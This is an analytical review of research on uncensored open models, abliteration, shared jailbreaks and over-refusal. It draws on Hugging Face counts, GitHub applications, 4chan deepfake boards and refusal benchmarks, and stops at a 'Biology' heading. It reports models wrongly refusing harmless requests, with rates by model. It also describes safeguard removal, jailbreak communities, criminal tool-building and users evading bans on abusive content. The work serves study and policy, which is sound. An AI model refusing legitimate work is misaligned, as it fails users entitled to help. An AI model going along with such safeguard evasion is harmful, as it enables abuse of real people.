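As of December 2026, there appears to be no survey or interview study of people who make or run uncensored models. 10a Labs studied producers' motives by examining their repositories instead of asking them.

The closest substitute is *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own hardware. The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025. Some members complained about "paternalistic" filters, and one compared a model restricted for safety to a knife too dull to cut. Members used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things, and some defended the role-play as a safer alternative to pornography.

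These subjects took up a fairly small part of the discussion. Lee and colleagues labelled 34 passages as about censorship and 42 as about role-play, compared with 284 about tinkering, 144 about cost and 129 about privacy. Many members liked building their own tools, already owned a suitable computer or did not want to send private data to a company. One used models in therapy and needed to keep patients' information confidential. People like these have reasons to run a local model even if no chatbot has refused their requests.

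The counts can't be used to rank the motives, however. They count passages rather than people, so one member could add several, and a single researcher did all the labelling. In some of the passages about cost, members argue that commercial services are cheaper, and in a few of those about role-play, they criticize it. More importantly, the members were explaining why they used open models, and most open models still have their safeguards. Someone who chose a local model for privacy would need a further reason to choose an uncensored one. The posts also predate the late-2025 release of the tool that automated abliteration, so they may not represent people who took up uncensored models once removing safeguards became easy.

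Security professionals also have reason to dislike refusals, because their legitimate requests can look like a criminal's. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Of these, 159 had used AI tools for this work in the previous year. When asked what kept them from using AI more, 47.8% of the 159 named limits on resources and services, 36.5% named the tools' capability and reliability, and 33.3% named data and compliance rules. Yu and colleagues do not list refusals among the main constraints, although a category as broad as service limits could include some.

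Many of the testers had the opposite complaint. Among the AI users, 27% said one of their most frequent problems was a tool straying beyond the permitted targets or other safety boundaries. The figure was 43% among those who gave the AI a goal and let it plan the work. And 85% of all respondents would keep a person involved even if AI could do the whole job. This makes sense because limits on an agent's targets protect the tester, who has permission to attack only certain systems and may have to answer for an agent that attacks others.

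Yu and colleagues also had to deal with refusals themselves when they ran an experiment in which 20 testers worked with an AI agent. They chose the agent's underlying model partly because it could do authorised work without frequent safety interruptions, so they had no need to jailbreak a stricter model or alter its weights. Questions about getting round refusals would miss people who simply choose a different model.

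## How many uncensored models exist and who makes them

Uncensored models are easier to find than their users, because most of the known models are on Hugging Face, where anyone can search for them. Three studies have counted the uncensored models there. Their totals range from 3,471 to 11,598, mostly because each study counted something different.

### Three counts

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files, usually for one model) from 1,303 accounts. The search words also included "roleplay". People can train a model to play a character without removing its refusals, so some of these repositories probably hold models that still refuse.

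Sokhansanj tested 20 models that already appeared to be altered, and they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for ordinary models. Of the 20, 18 had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the result suggests that models with those labels usually comply with unsafe requests, but not that most of the 8,608 do. The 19.2% is also uncertain because it comes from only five models. One of them complied with 39% of the requests, and without it the average would be about 14%. Some of the 50 requests were also unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty.

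Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find uncensored models that aren't described as uncensored. They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), and linked each one to the models and training data it came from. A model made by training an uncensored model on toxic data is probably uncensored too, even if it isn't described that way. They used 2,436 labelled models, half of them uncensored, to train a neural network to label the rest. It classified 11,598 models as uncensored as of July 2025.

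The network agreed with nearly 99% of the existing labels, while keyword matching agreed with only 74%, which suggests that keyword counts are rough. But the labels themselves came mostly from models' tags and descriptions, so both methods could misclassify a model with a misleading description. Lin and colleagues also tested 84 of the models classified as uncensored and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 censored models.

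The bigger problem is that Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as "uncensored", even if it never had them. Their most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model, which means its developer has trained it to continue text but not yet to behave as an assistant. Seven of the ten most downloaded entries are original releases from Mistral and EleutherAI. Together these seven have about 73 million downloads, or roughly 40% of the total implied by the study's average. They may well produce harmful text, but nobody removed safeguards to make them, so they aren't evidence of why people do that.

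About three quarters of the 11,598 models are also compressed copies, and without them the total falls to about 2,950. Only 548 of the models had been abliterated.

10a Labs searched for keywords in several languages, checked the accounts of 15 known producers, and found 17,727 candidate models. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The number of originals is the closest estimate of how often someone removed a model's safeguards and published the result.

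Nobody compared GPT-5's decisions about what had been done to the models with human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. Sokhansanj found that GPT-5 agreed with human grading on 99.3% of 300 answers, but judging whether an answer complies with a request is a different task from inferring from a model's description how someone changed it.

Journalists and bloggers have made simpler counts. NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) counted 8,159 models with that word on 23 September 2026. Such searches leave out models uncensored by other methods, unless they carry the same label. The tenfold rise probably also exaggerates the overall growth in safeguard removal, because abliteration was new in 2024 and some producers may have switched to it from retraining.

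| Source | Date of data | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including base models and copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match keywords, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original uncensored models since January 2024 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies since January 2024 | 8,164 |
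| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |
| Guézennec | September 2026 | Models with the word "abliterated" | 8,159 |

The last three rows don't form a trend, since they come from different searches.

### Downloads

The models in Sokhansanj's set had 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting about a tenth of the repositories, for which no figure was available. At the time, one ordinary model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face. Uncensored models were therefore a small part of open-weight AI in 2025, even if the search missed many of them.

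That comparison is now more than a year old. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, reports 133.8 million downloads of the same Alibaba model by May 2026. There is no matching new total for uncensored models, but their downloads have probably grown a lot too. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 shows 2.77 million downloads for one of them, without stating the period.

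These figures differ from the number of users for reasons besides repeat downloads. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, and Lambert and Brand warn that bots and automated software tests inflate the total, especially for small models. Downloads can also undercount users, because a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. These errors may not affect all models equally. If automated tests mostly fetch ordinary models, for instance, downloads will understate the share of people who use uncensored ones.

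### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had produced an uncensored model. Of these accounts, 61% had published only one, and together they made less than a fifth of the original uncensored models. Another 22 accounts made 31%, about 49 each, and the remaining accounts made about half.

Someone who publishes only one uncensored model may have wanted it for a particular purpose or tried the technique out of curiosity. The most prolific producers are less likely to be reacting to refusals they encountered themselves. One of them altered models from 72 families in 79 days, which left little time to find out what each one refused. Sokhansanj also noticed that the number of uncensored models seemed to jump after major releases of open models, which suggests that some people routinely alter new models. For them, removing safeguards looks more like a hobby or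 a service to others than a way to get a request answered.

Redistribution is more concentrated. 10a Labs identified at least 1,011 redistributors, but three of them made 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That redistributor describes itself as a team and runs a partly automated system that takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far, so its output partly reflects what other people ask for. The second largest chose models by looking for words associated with uncensoring.

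Downloads are concentrated too. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounts received 60.6% of all downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but the results show it was the top five.) Sokhansanj infers that making reliable models takes expertise and that users prefer accounts with a good reputation. Or users may simply want a copy that runs on their computer, and a few accounts make most of those.

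### Which models people alter

People mostly alter models they can run at home. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop or a consumer graphics card.

The choice of which models to uncensor also seems to follow popularity. Chinese models accounted for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Nothing in these figures suggests that most of the alterations are motivated by Chinese political censorship. If they were, Chinese models should be more common among uncensored models than among modified models in general, but Lambert and Brand found that by February 2026, Chinese models were the starting point for 70% of all new derivatives (models adapted for any purpose). The two studies treat copies differently, so the gap may not be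 real. 10a Labs also attributes the shift to the availability of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than to a preference for Chinese ones.

Sokhansanj proposes that a model's resistance to alteration also affects how often people uncensor it. Microsoft's Phi models made up 3.5% of uncensored models from before March 2025 but only 1.4% of later ones, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that people had found Phi's safeguards hard to remove, perhaps because its training for reasoning tasks had embedded them more deeply. If so, developers could deter people from removing safeguards by making them harder to remove.

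The study didn't test any Phi models, though, and its other results don't fit the idea well. Altered versions of Meta's Llama were among the least compliant in the test, which suggests that Llama's safeguards are relatively hard to remove completely. Yet Llama was by far the most frequently altered family, with 4,386 uncensored versions. Phi's safeguards can also be removed. Lin and colleagues mention an uncensored version that a company made for offensive cybersecurity work and used in a commercial service.

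Phi may simply be less popular. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, and none of the 70 is a Phi model. Qwen models appear in all seven lists, and Qwen's share of uncensored models rose from 16.6% to 32.1% while Phi's fell. Phi's share could have fallen even if people didn't alter fewer Phi models, because the total number of uncensored models could have grown faster than the number based on Phi.

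Popularity is the better explanation on this evidence, but the lists date from May 2026, so they can't show whether Phi became less popular at the right time. A proper test would apply the same removal method to Phi and similar models, then check how often each still refused. It would also compare how often people alter Phi to remove refusals with how often they adapt it for other purposes.

### How copies outlive a deleted original

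A copy survives the deletion of the original because it has its own weights and sits in a different account. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies in total, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two each. Some originals may have no copies at all, and deleting one of these would remove it from public view unless another site also hosted it. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models in their study had spread from Hugging Face to other hosting platforms.

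Old models can also stay in use through their copies. In a collection saved by the Hugging Face user floatingtowel27, a compressed copy of a 2023 uncensored model shows 14,400 downloads, while the original shows 332.

That is only one pair, and Sokhansanj found the opposite pattern overall. Compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, so Sokhansanj described them as infrastructure rather than a guide to actual use. The 10.1% is probably too low, because the largest redistributor received 21.5% of all downloads in the same data and mainly publishes compressed copies. Sokhansanj identified compression from labels rather than from the files, and a third of the repositories had labels too unclear to use.

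Deleting a redistributor's account doesn't necessarily remove the models either. After 10a Labs collected their data, the second-largest redistributor's account disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs write that these persist as copies elsewhere. This is plausible, because the account had only repackaged other people's models, and anyone with access to the originals could do so again. But someone would have to check each model to find out how many are still available.

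### The tool of November 2025

The release of a tool that automated abliteration in late 2025 was close to a natural experiment, because it made removing safeguards much easier without making models refuse more than before. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

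10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, when they made up 55.5% of the month's originals. The other 106 originals that month slightly exceeded the earlier monthly average, so the tool didn't simply replace older methods.

The tool's release also brought in new producers. Their number rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055, with about 92 new accounts appearing each month after the release, compared with 29 a month before it. This is good evidence that some people had been willing to remove safeguards but lacked the skill or patience. The decision rule predicts that more people will remove safeguards when doing so gets easier.

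However, the increase in models overstates the increase in demand. When each model takes only a few minutes to make, a person may publish several without a strong reason to want any of them. The tool's users made 4.6 models each on average, and some of them may have been more interested in the tool than in the models it produced. People who retrained models on data without refusals averaged 2.1. About 49% of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% for retraining methods.

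The comparison with earlier months also has weaknesses. The average of 89 includes the first months of 2024, before Arditi and colleagues published their work on abliteration, so output just before the tool's release may have been above that average. Interest in open models was also growing quickly. Lambert and Brand report that downloads of the models they track rose sixfold in the year to March 2026. Some producers also tag their models with the tool's name, which may make these models easier for researchers to find than older ones.

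The tool also may not account for the whole rise. It is known to have produced 54% of the 338 new originals a month in early 2026. That leaves about 155 a month not linked to it, well above the old average for all methods combined. Some of those may be unlabelled products of the tool, since 10a Labs could not link 38% of all originals to a specific tool or method. Otherwise, something else was also increasing production, such as the release of new models to alter. But gradual growth in open models can't easily explain such an abrupt change in November, so the tool was very probably a major cause.

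The figures measure willingness to make uncensored models, not demand to use them. Anyone who only wanted to use one could already download it before November. The roughly 415 new producers are few compared with the people behind 43 million downloads, even if many downloads were repeats, and some of the producers' models may have had no users. 10a Labs found that growth in applications built on uncensored models began in mid-2025, as such models were becoming easier to install and months before the tool appeared. Use may therefore depend more on how easily people can run these models than on how many there are. Comparing downloads from before and after November would be a better test, but Sokhansanj's data end about two months too early.

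## What jailbreaks and uncensored models are used for

The number of uncensored models reveals little about how people use them. Better evidence comes from the applications that programmers build on these models, the jailbreaks that people share, and the records of companies that run models for others. This evidence only covers people who publish their work or use someone else's server, so researchers have to infer from it what happens on private computers.

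### Applications built on uncensored models

10a Labs searched the code-hosting site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that ran on an uncensored model, used one by default or recommended one. A language model sorted them by function, but nobody checked its sorting against human judgements. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing programs 16% each. Sexual role-play and storytelling accounted for 92 applications, or just under 6%, and nine were dedicated malware generators.

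10a Labs also classified the same applications by intent. It judged 411 of them (25%) explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards, and the other 1,232 (75%) ambiguous. Every application has both a function and an intent, so a security tool could be either malicious or ambiguous. Some of the malicious applications have functions that don't sound dangerous. The security tools, malware generators and sexual applications total 358, so at least 53 of the 411 must be chatbots, document processors or something else.

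10a Labs classed an application as ambiguous if it could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. They report no category for harmless applications, so even a program for summarising old letters would presumably be ambiguous. A chatbot that answers every question can help a novelist or a fraudster, and its code would be the same in both cases. The applications that use one company's uncensored models or service include coding assistants and a copy of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

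It is doubtful that all developers of the ambiguous applications deliberately chose to go without safeguards, although 10a Labs regards the choice as deliberate. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because a popular program for running models at home offers it by default. A developer who wanted a free local model may have picked it for convenience. This seems especially likely for document processing, although someone who works with crime reports or medical records might well have run into refusals.

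In Lin and colleagues' study of GitHub, by contrast, two security professionals reviewed 229 applications built on uncensored models and found that most had benign purposes. They judged only 14 (6%) malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. Lin and colleagues also examined 52 web services that ran on such models. In the table, their GitHub column covers only the 14 applications judged malicious, and a web service can appear in more than one row.

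| Use | GitHub, 10a Labs | GitHub, Lin and colleagues | Web services, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | 76 (5%) | 11 (5%) | 37 (71%) |
| Sexual storytelling | 16 (1%) | 3 (1%) | 8 (15%) |
| Security, hacking or malware | 266 (16%) | None | 10 (19%) |
| Total examined | 1,643 | 229 | 52 |

The two GitHub studies report similar shares of sexual applications, so their disagreement about malicious use must come from the other applications. At least 319 of the applications that 10a Labs called malicious were unrelated to sexual role-play or storytelling, whereas Lin and colleagues found no malicious applications of that kind. Some of the difference may reflect a real change, since 10a Labs' data are more recent, but much of it probably comes from different standards for judging whether a security tool or an unrestricted chatbot is malicious.

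Sexual role-play is far more common among the web services than on GitHub. One reason is that GitHub over-represents people who can program, and a person who wants an erotic chat is more likely to visit a website than to publish code. The other is that Lin and colleagues included every entry from two directories of adult chatbots, in addition to searching five general directories of AI products for words related to "uncensored". The 71% is therefore too high as an estimate for uncensored web services in general.

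Most of the GitHub applications also seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars (bookmarks that show interest), an average of roughly seven each. The sexual applications averaged 3.7. One developer's hacking assistant had 201 stars, and the same person's malware generator had 25. Stars don't measure use, but these numbers suggest that many of the applications are personal projects, so counting applications is a poor way to estimate how many people use uncensored models for each purpose.

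### Shared jailbreaks

Collections of jailbreaks are older than most uncensored models. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks, which the researchers sorted into 131 "communities", or clusters of similar prompts.

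At least 803 accounts had shared a jailbreak, 79% of them only one. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced nine each on average. Similarly, many people publish one uncensored model, and a few make a hobby of it. Fortune (2023) reported on a website where visitors voted on how well jailbreaks worked, which fits the curiosity that early jailbreakers described in interviews.

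It is harder to tell what people wanted from the jailbroken models. A shared jailbreak is often a general-purpose prompt to which each user adds a request, so the collection contains few of the requests themselves. To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues had to write their own questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy prohibited at the time. These included malware, hate speech and pornography, but also political lobbying and legal opinions. Someone using a jailbreak in 2023 could therefore have been asking a fairly ordinary question, such as one about a tenancy dispute.

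Reddit's main forum for jailbreaks, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and over 229,000 when Reddit closed it in December 2025. According to PiunikaWeb, Reddit's notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. That rule doesn't show what members used jailbreaks for or which activity led to the ban.

PiunikaWeb reported that members of the closed forum were moving to Discord servers and that some were taking their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no numbers. The move is plausible because people had changed platforms before. Most new jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September more than three quarters came from websites. Discord servers are harder to study than a public forum because joining requires an invitation link, so closing the forum may have hidden more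 jailbreaking than it prevented.

### Sexual fiction and role-play

A sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it harms that person, whereas an erotic story about invented adults harms no identifiable person, even if it breaks a company's rules. Studies of uncensored models don't always separate the two. Lin and colleagues, for instance, list sexual role-play as a cybercriminal activity alongside hacking and malicious code.

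Descriptions of uncensored models often advertise sexual uses. Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of the models in their study, including base models and copies. About 44% advertised uncensored content in general, 30% sexual role-play, 21% sexual content and 20% sexual storytelling. Only 4% advertised offensive cybersecurity, and 3% medical advice or anatomy. Many models fall into several categories, so the sexual percentages can't be added together. The counts may exaggerate the variety of sexual models, because a compressed copy usually keeps the description of the original. But copying alone is unlikely to explain why sexual role-play was advertised about eight times as often as offensive cybersecurity.

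Descriptions show what producers expect people to want. The largest source of data on what people actually do is OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from its records. According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, role-play made up 52% of the use of open models, and programming 15 to 20%.

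The 52% can't be read as an estimate of sexual use, because Aubakirova and colleagues counted role-playing games, creative dialogue and all adult content as "roleplay", even erotic requests that involved no role-playing. They couldn't read the conversations. Software categorized only about 0.25% of prompts and responses, using at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The users had agreed to share data in return for a discount, which people with embarrassing or illegal requests had reason to refuse.

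Token counts also measure the amount of text rather than the number of users, and a long role-play session can use far more tokens than a short question. Much of this role-play probably took place on models that still had their safeguards. The figure is therefore better evidence of demand for role-play than for uncensored models, but role-players are likely to encounter refusals because stories often contain sex or violence.

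People who use AI companions discuss sex in public less than one might expect from these numbers. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used three language models to classify 5,504 posts from Reddit communities for companion apps. The main topic of 970 posts was the user's relationship with their own bot. Of these, 452 focused on companionship, 445 on romance, and 73 (7.5%) on sexual content.

This figure counts posts, and sexual use could be much more common than it suggests. Fabes gave each post only one main topic, so a post about companionship that mentioned erotic role-play counted as companionship. Some communities may prohibit explicit posts, and people may prefer not to discuss their sex lives with strangers. The search terms also favoured words about attachment, such as "soulmate". A separate category for creative storytelling included role-play, so some erotic fiction may have been counted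 there.

A 2023 incident suggests that sexual role-play mattered to many users even if they seldom posted about it. The companion app Replika removed erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Users wrote of grief and betrayal, moderators posted suicide-prevention resources, and within weeks the company began to restore the feature. Fabes reports that users felt they had lost a partner as well as a function, because the bots' personalities seemed to have changed. For such users, a new restriction differs from an ordinary refusal because it takes away something they already had.

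Some users try to get round a service's rules even when it permits adult fiction. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, some of whom paid at least $19.99 a month. The service banned role-play prompts that involved child sexual abuse and had begun to remove them, but some users wrote new prompts to evade the ban. These users already had access to adult fiction, so a lack of it can't have been their reason.

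### Sexual images of real people

The evidence on sexual abuse of real people mostly concerns models that make images and video. Many of these have few safeguards to begin with, so their users often haven't removed any. People customise them with small add-on files trained on photographs of a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 publicly available model variants for imitating real people, with almost 15 million downloads in total.

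In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where anonymous users ask each other for sexual pictures. Over 41 days in early 2026, they found 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos that depicted people without their consent. Open models were the main tools. One family accounted for over 42% of the images, and another model for 66.5% of the videos.

About 56% of the items depicted people who were not celebrities. The software that classified them was right for 88 of 100 test images, so the exact share is uncertain, but ordinary people clearly make up a large part of it. Cui and colleagues contrast the 56% with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift from public figures to people in users' own social circles. But part of the difference arises because the earlier researchers studied a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, while the 4chan board had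 no such rule.

Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, seem to contradict this finding. They analysed 282,154 comments from another 4chan board between June and November 2025, and found 6,098 requests for images of celebrities but only 190 for images of private individuals. Cui and colleagues saw nearly three times as many requests for non-celebrities as for celebrities. The users of the two boards may want different things. Medeiros and colleagues also analysed only text, for ethical reasons. A request for an image of a private individual may consist of a photograph and a few words, which their method would recognise much less easily than a famous name.

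The study by Medeiros and colleagues is more useful on why people learn to use the tools. Users posted 17,702 requests for images, and the study counted only 62 that others fulfilled. That is probably an undercount, because it leaves out images that weren't posted as direct replies to requests. Even so, many people who asked for images apparently didn't get them, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that this encourages some to make their own. Of 172 named users who posted generated content, 71 had first taken part in some other way, and 40 of those 71 had interacted with members who taught others how to use the tools.

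Some of these users wanted to avoid the law. Experienced members moved their more extreme material to an encrypted messaging app, and one said the law didn't technically cover sharing there. Medeiros and colleagues also suggest that users moved to 4chan after a large model-sharing site removed its models of real people in May 2025. They base this on a rise in mentions of tools and files in July and August, but their data begin in June, so the rise can't be compared with activity before the removal.

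People also make such requests on ordinary image tools. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics set up a decoy image editor on Hugging Face that recorded requests without making any pictures. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Nothing marked the editor as an adult tool, but about 73% of submissions were sexual, and 83% of those (about 60% of all submissions) asked it to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. AI Forensics also reported that 6.7% targeted a minor.

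The decoy counted requests, not users, and some users may have tried repeatedly because it never returned a picture. Some of the people pictured may also have been fictional. But these users had little need to bypass safeguards. AI Forensics gave nine leading image-editing models on the site an AI-generated picture of a woman and plainly asked them to make her topless, and seven complied. The absence of jailbreaks or altered models on such a site would therefore not be evidence that people weren't using it for abuse.

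### Crime and extremism

Criminals were using language models before tools made it easy to remove safeguards. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined 212 malicious applications of these models. According to Lin and colleagues, the applications wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and produced code for exploiting software flaws, and some ran on uncensored models. Because the study began with malicious applications, it shows that criminals use uncensored models but not how many of the people using them are criminals.

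Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of the uncensored models they had identified. They found 32 relevant listings, of which 20 promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced members explained how to build a local substitute for the chatbots that criminals sell. These members had already found tools that would help with crime but wanted a cheaper one, so cost can motivate criminals too.

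The 32 listings are a minimum, since sellers have little reason to name the model behind a product. One web service in the study had renamed its uncensored models, and Lin and colleagues could identify them only from users' discussions. Erotic role-play was one of the main uses that forum members discussed, alongside hacking and malicious code, so a listing on a criminal forum doesn't prove a criminal purpose.

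Security tools are especially hard to classify. Lin and colleagues found two commercial services, both built on uncensored models for offensive cybersecurity, whose home pages offer sample questions about how to carry out attacks. A penetration tester and an intruder might both ask these questions, and a record of the conversation would often not be enough to tell them apart, because the tester's permission is usually recorded elsewhere, such as in a contract. Members of underground forums discuss some of these services, so a product made for professionals can also attract criminals.

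Evidence of extremist use is thinner. About 2% of the models in Lin and colleagues' study advertised hateful or insulting speech. One GitHub application imitated Hitler, using a model that its maker had trained on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts, while two ordinary models refused over 90% of them. The maker had started from a base model, which had no trained refusals to remove. The application's answers don't show whether its maker was a propagandist, a prankster or someone interested in history. The pro-ISIS chat member's claim about explosives, if true, is clearer evidence of intent.

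The underground forums give instructions for building local substitutes, which could make criminal use harder to observe because no provider would have records of it. If more criminals switch to models on their own computers, companies may detect fewer cases even while the number of crimes rises.

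## How often models refuse legitimate requests and how users react

Over-refusal is the easiest motive to measure, because researchers can send a model harmless requests and count how many it refuses. The rate is now very low on most subjects, but it is often much higher in biology and security, even when the overall average is low. The effect of refusals on what people do is harder to measure, because researchers tend to ask participants how they feel about a refusal rather than whether they would remove a safeguard.

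### How the tests work

A benchmark for over-refusal is a collection of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. A model may refuse that request because of the word "kill", which here means stopping a program written in Python. Researchers send every request to the model, decide which responses are refusals and report the share refused. They usually test harmful requests too, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

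XSTest, the first benchmark to measure how often models refuse harmless requests, had 250 handwritten requests in ten categories, and OR-Bench later expanded the idea to 80,000. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench compared 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, explain that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to refuse some harmless ones that resemble them. Having models reason before answering has reduced these mistakes less than developers hoped. Kim and Kumar argue that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model was going to make anyway. When they gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models, the models' reasoning seldom explored a harmful response. Because every prompt was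 harmful, the test is only indirect evidence about how models treat harmless ones.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are identified. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, had two models from other companies judge each response, and counted a refusal only if both agreed. GPT-5 mini refused 20.9% of a large mixture of harmless and harmful prompts by this method. A simple search for stock refusal phrases gave 32.8%, because the model often began with such a phrase and then answered the question. For Claude Opus 5, the judges found a rate of 11.5%, but the search gave only 7.0% because it missed refusals worded more conversationally.

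### Rates in 2026

Jordan tested six models in August 2026, and the table shows the share of requests each one refused. OR-Bench-Hard contains OR-Bench's most difficult prompts, and FalseReject is a newer set of harmless requests. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
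| Claude Opus 5, blocked by a filter | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

XSTest is now too easy for these models to reveal differences between them. The other two sets of harmless requests concentrate on the kind that models tend to refuse wrongly, so their higher refusal rates don't show how often ordinary users are refused. They are more useful for comparing models. Gemini 3 Flash refused a third as many FalseReject requests as Haiku 4.5 but almost as many StrongREJECT ones, which suggests that it is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it refused 82.2%, compared with Haiku's 98.4%, so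 part of its advantage on harmless requests comes from being more lenient overall.

About half of Opus 5's refusals came from an external filter, which blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts in the test, while the model itself refused 790. Other researchers had labelled 517 of the 794 that the filter blocked as harmless. The filter would still block these 517 even if Anthropic trained the model never to refuse a harmless request.

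Developers' own tests give much lower rates. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic puts Opus 5's over-refusal rate at 0.09% when developers use it without a system prompt. The test requests cover sensitive subjects, but Anthropic doesn't describe them as especially deceptive, and it ran the test without the filters it applies in its products. So this rate and the 23.6% from OR-Bench-Hard (Opus 5's two figures combined) can both be accurate, and neither is the rate a typical customer experiences.

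In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages about 421 social and political topics, instead of using trick questions. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. The rates also changed without announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel, and the next month GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion. A user may therefore find that a model refuses a task it did a few weeks earlier.

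### Why a low error rate still produces many wrong refusals

In Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 on its chat site, with a system prompt that includes safety instructions, the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests and responded safely to 99.53% of harmful ones. Suppose people send it a million requests on sensitive subjects, and one in 1,000 (an invented figure) is harmful. For simplicity, assume every safe response to a harmful request is a refusal.

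- Of the 1,000 harmful requests, the model refuses about 995.
- Of the 999,000 legitimate requests, it refuses 0.34%, or about 3,397.

About 77% of its refusals are therefore mistakes, even though it correctly handles more than 99% of harmful requests and of legitimate ones. This percentage depends heavily on how many requests are harmful. If one in 100 were harmful, only 25% of the refusals would be mistakes. At these error rates, wrong refusals outnumber right ones whenever fewer than about one request in 300 is harmful.

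Models tend to repeat their wrong refusals. If the mistakes fell at random, someone who made 200 of these requests would have roughly an even chance of meeting at least one. Jordan sent the refused requests, except the clearly harmful ones, to the models four more times and found that they usually refused again. Depending on the model, only 2% to 15% of these requests produced a mixture of refusals and answers, although a looser way of counting raises this to between a fifth and a third. Asking again therefore seldom helps. A person whose work involves one of the affected subjects may meet the same refusal every day, while most people never see it.

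### Biology

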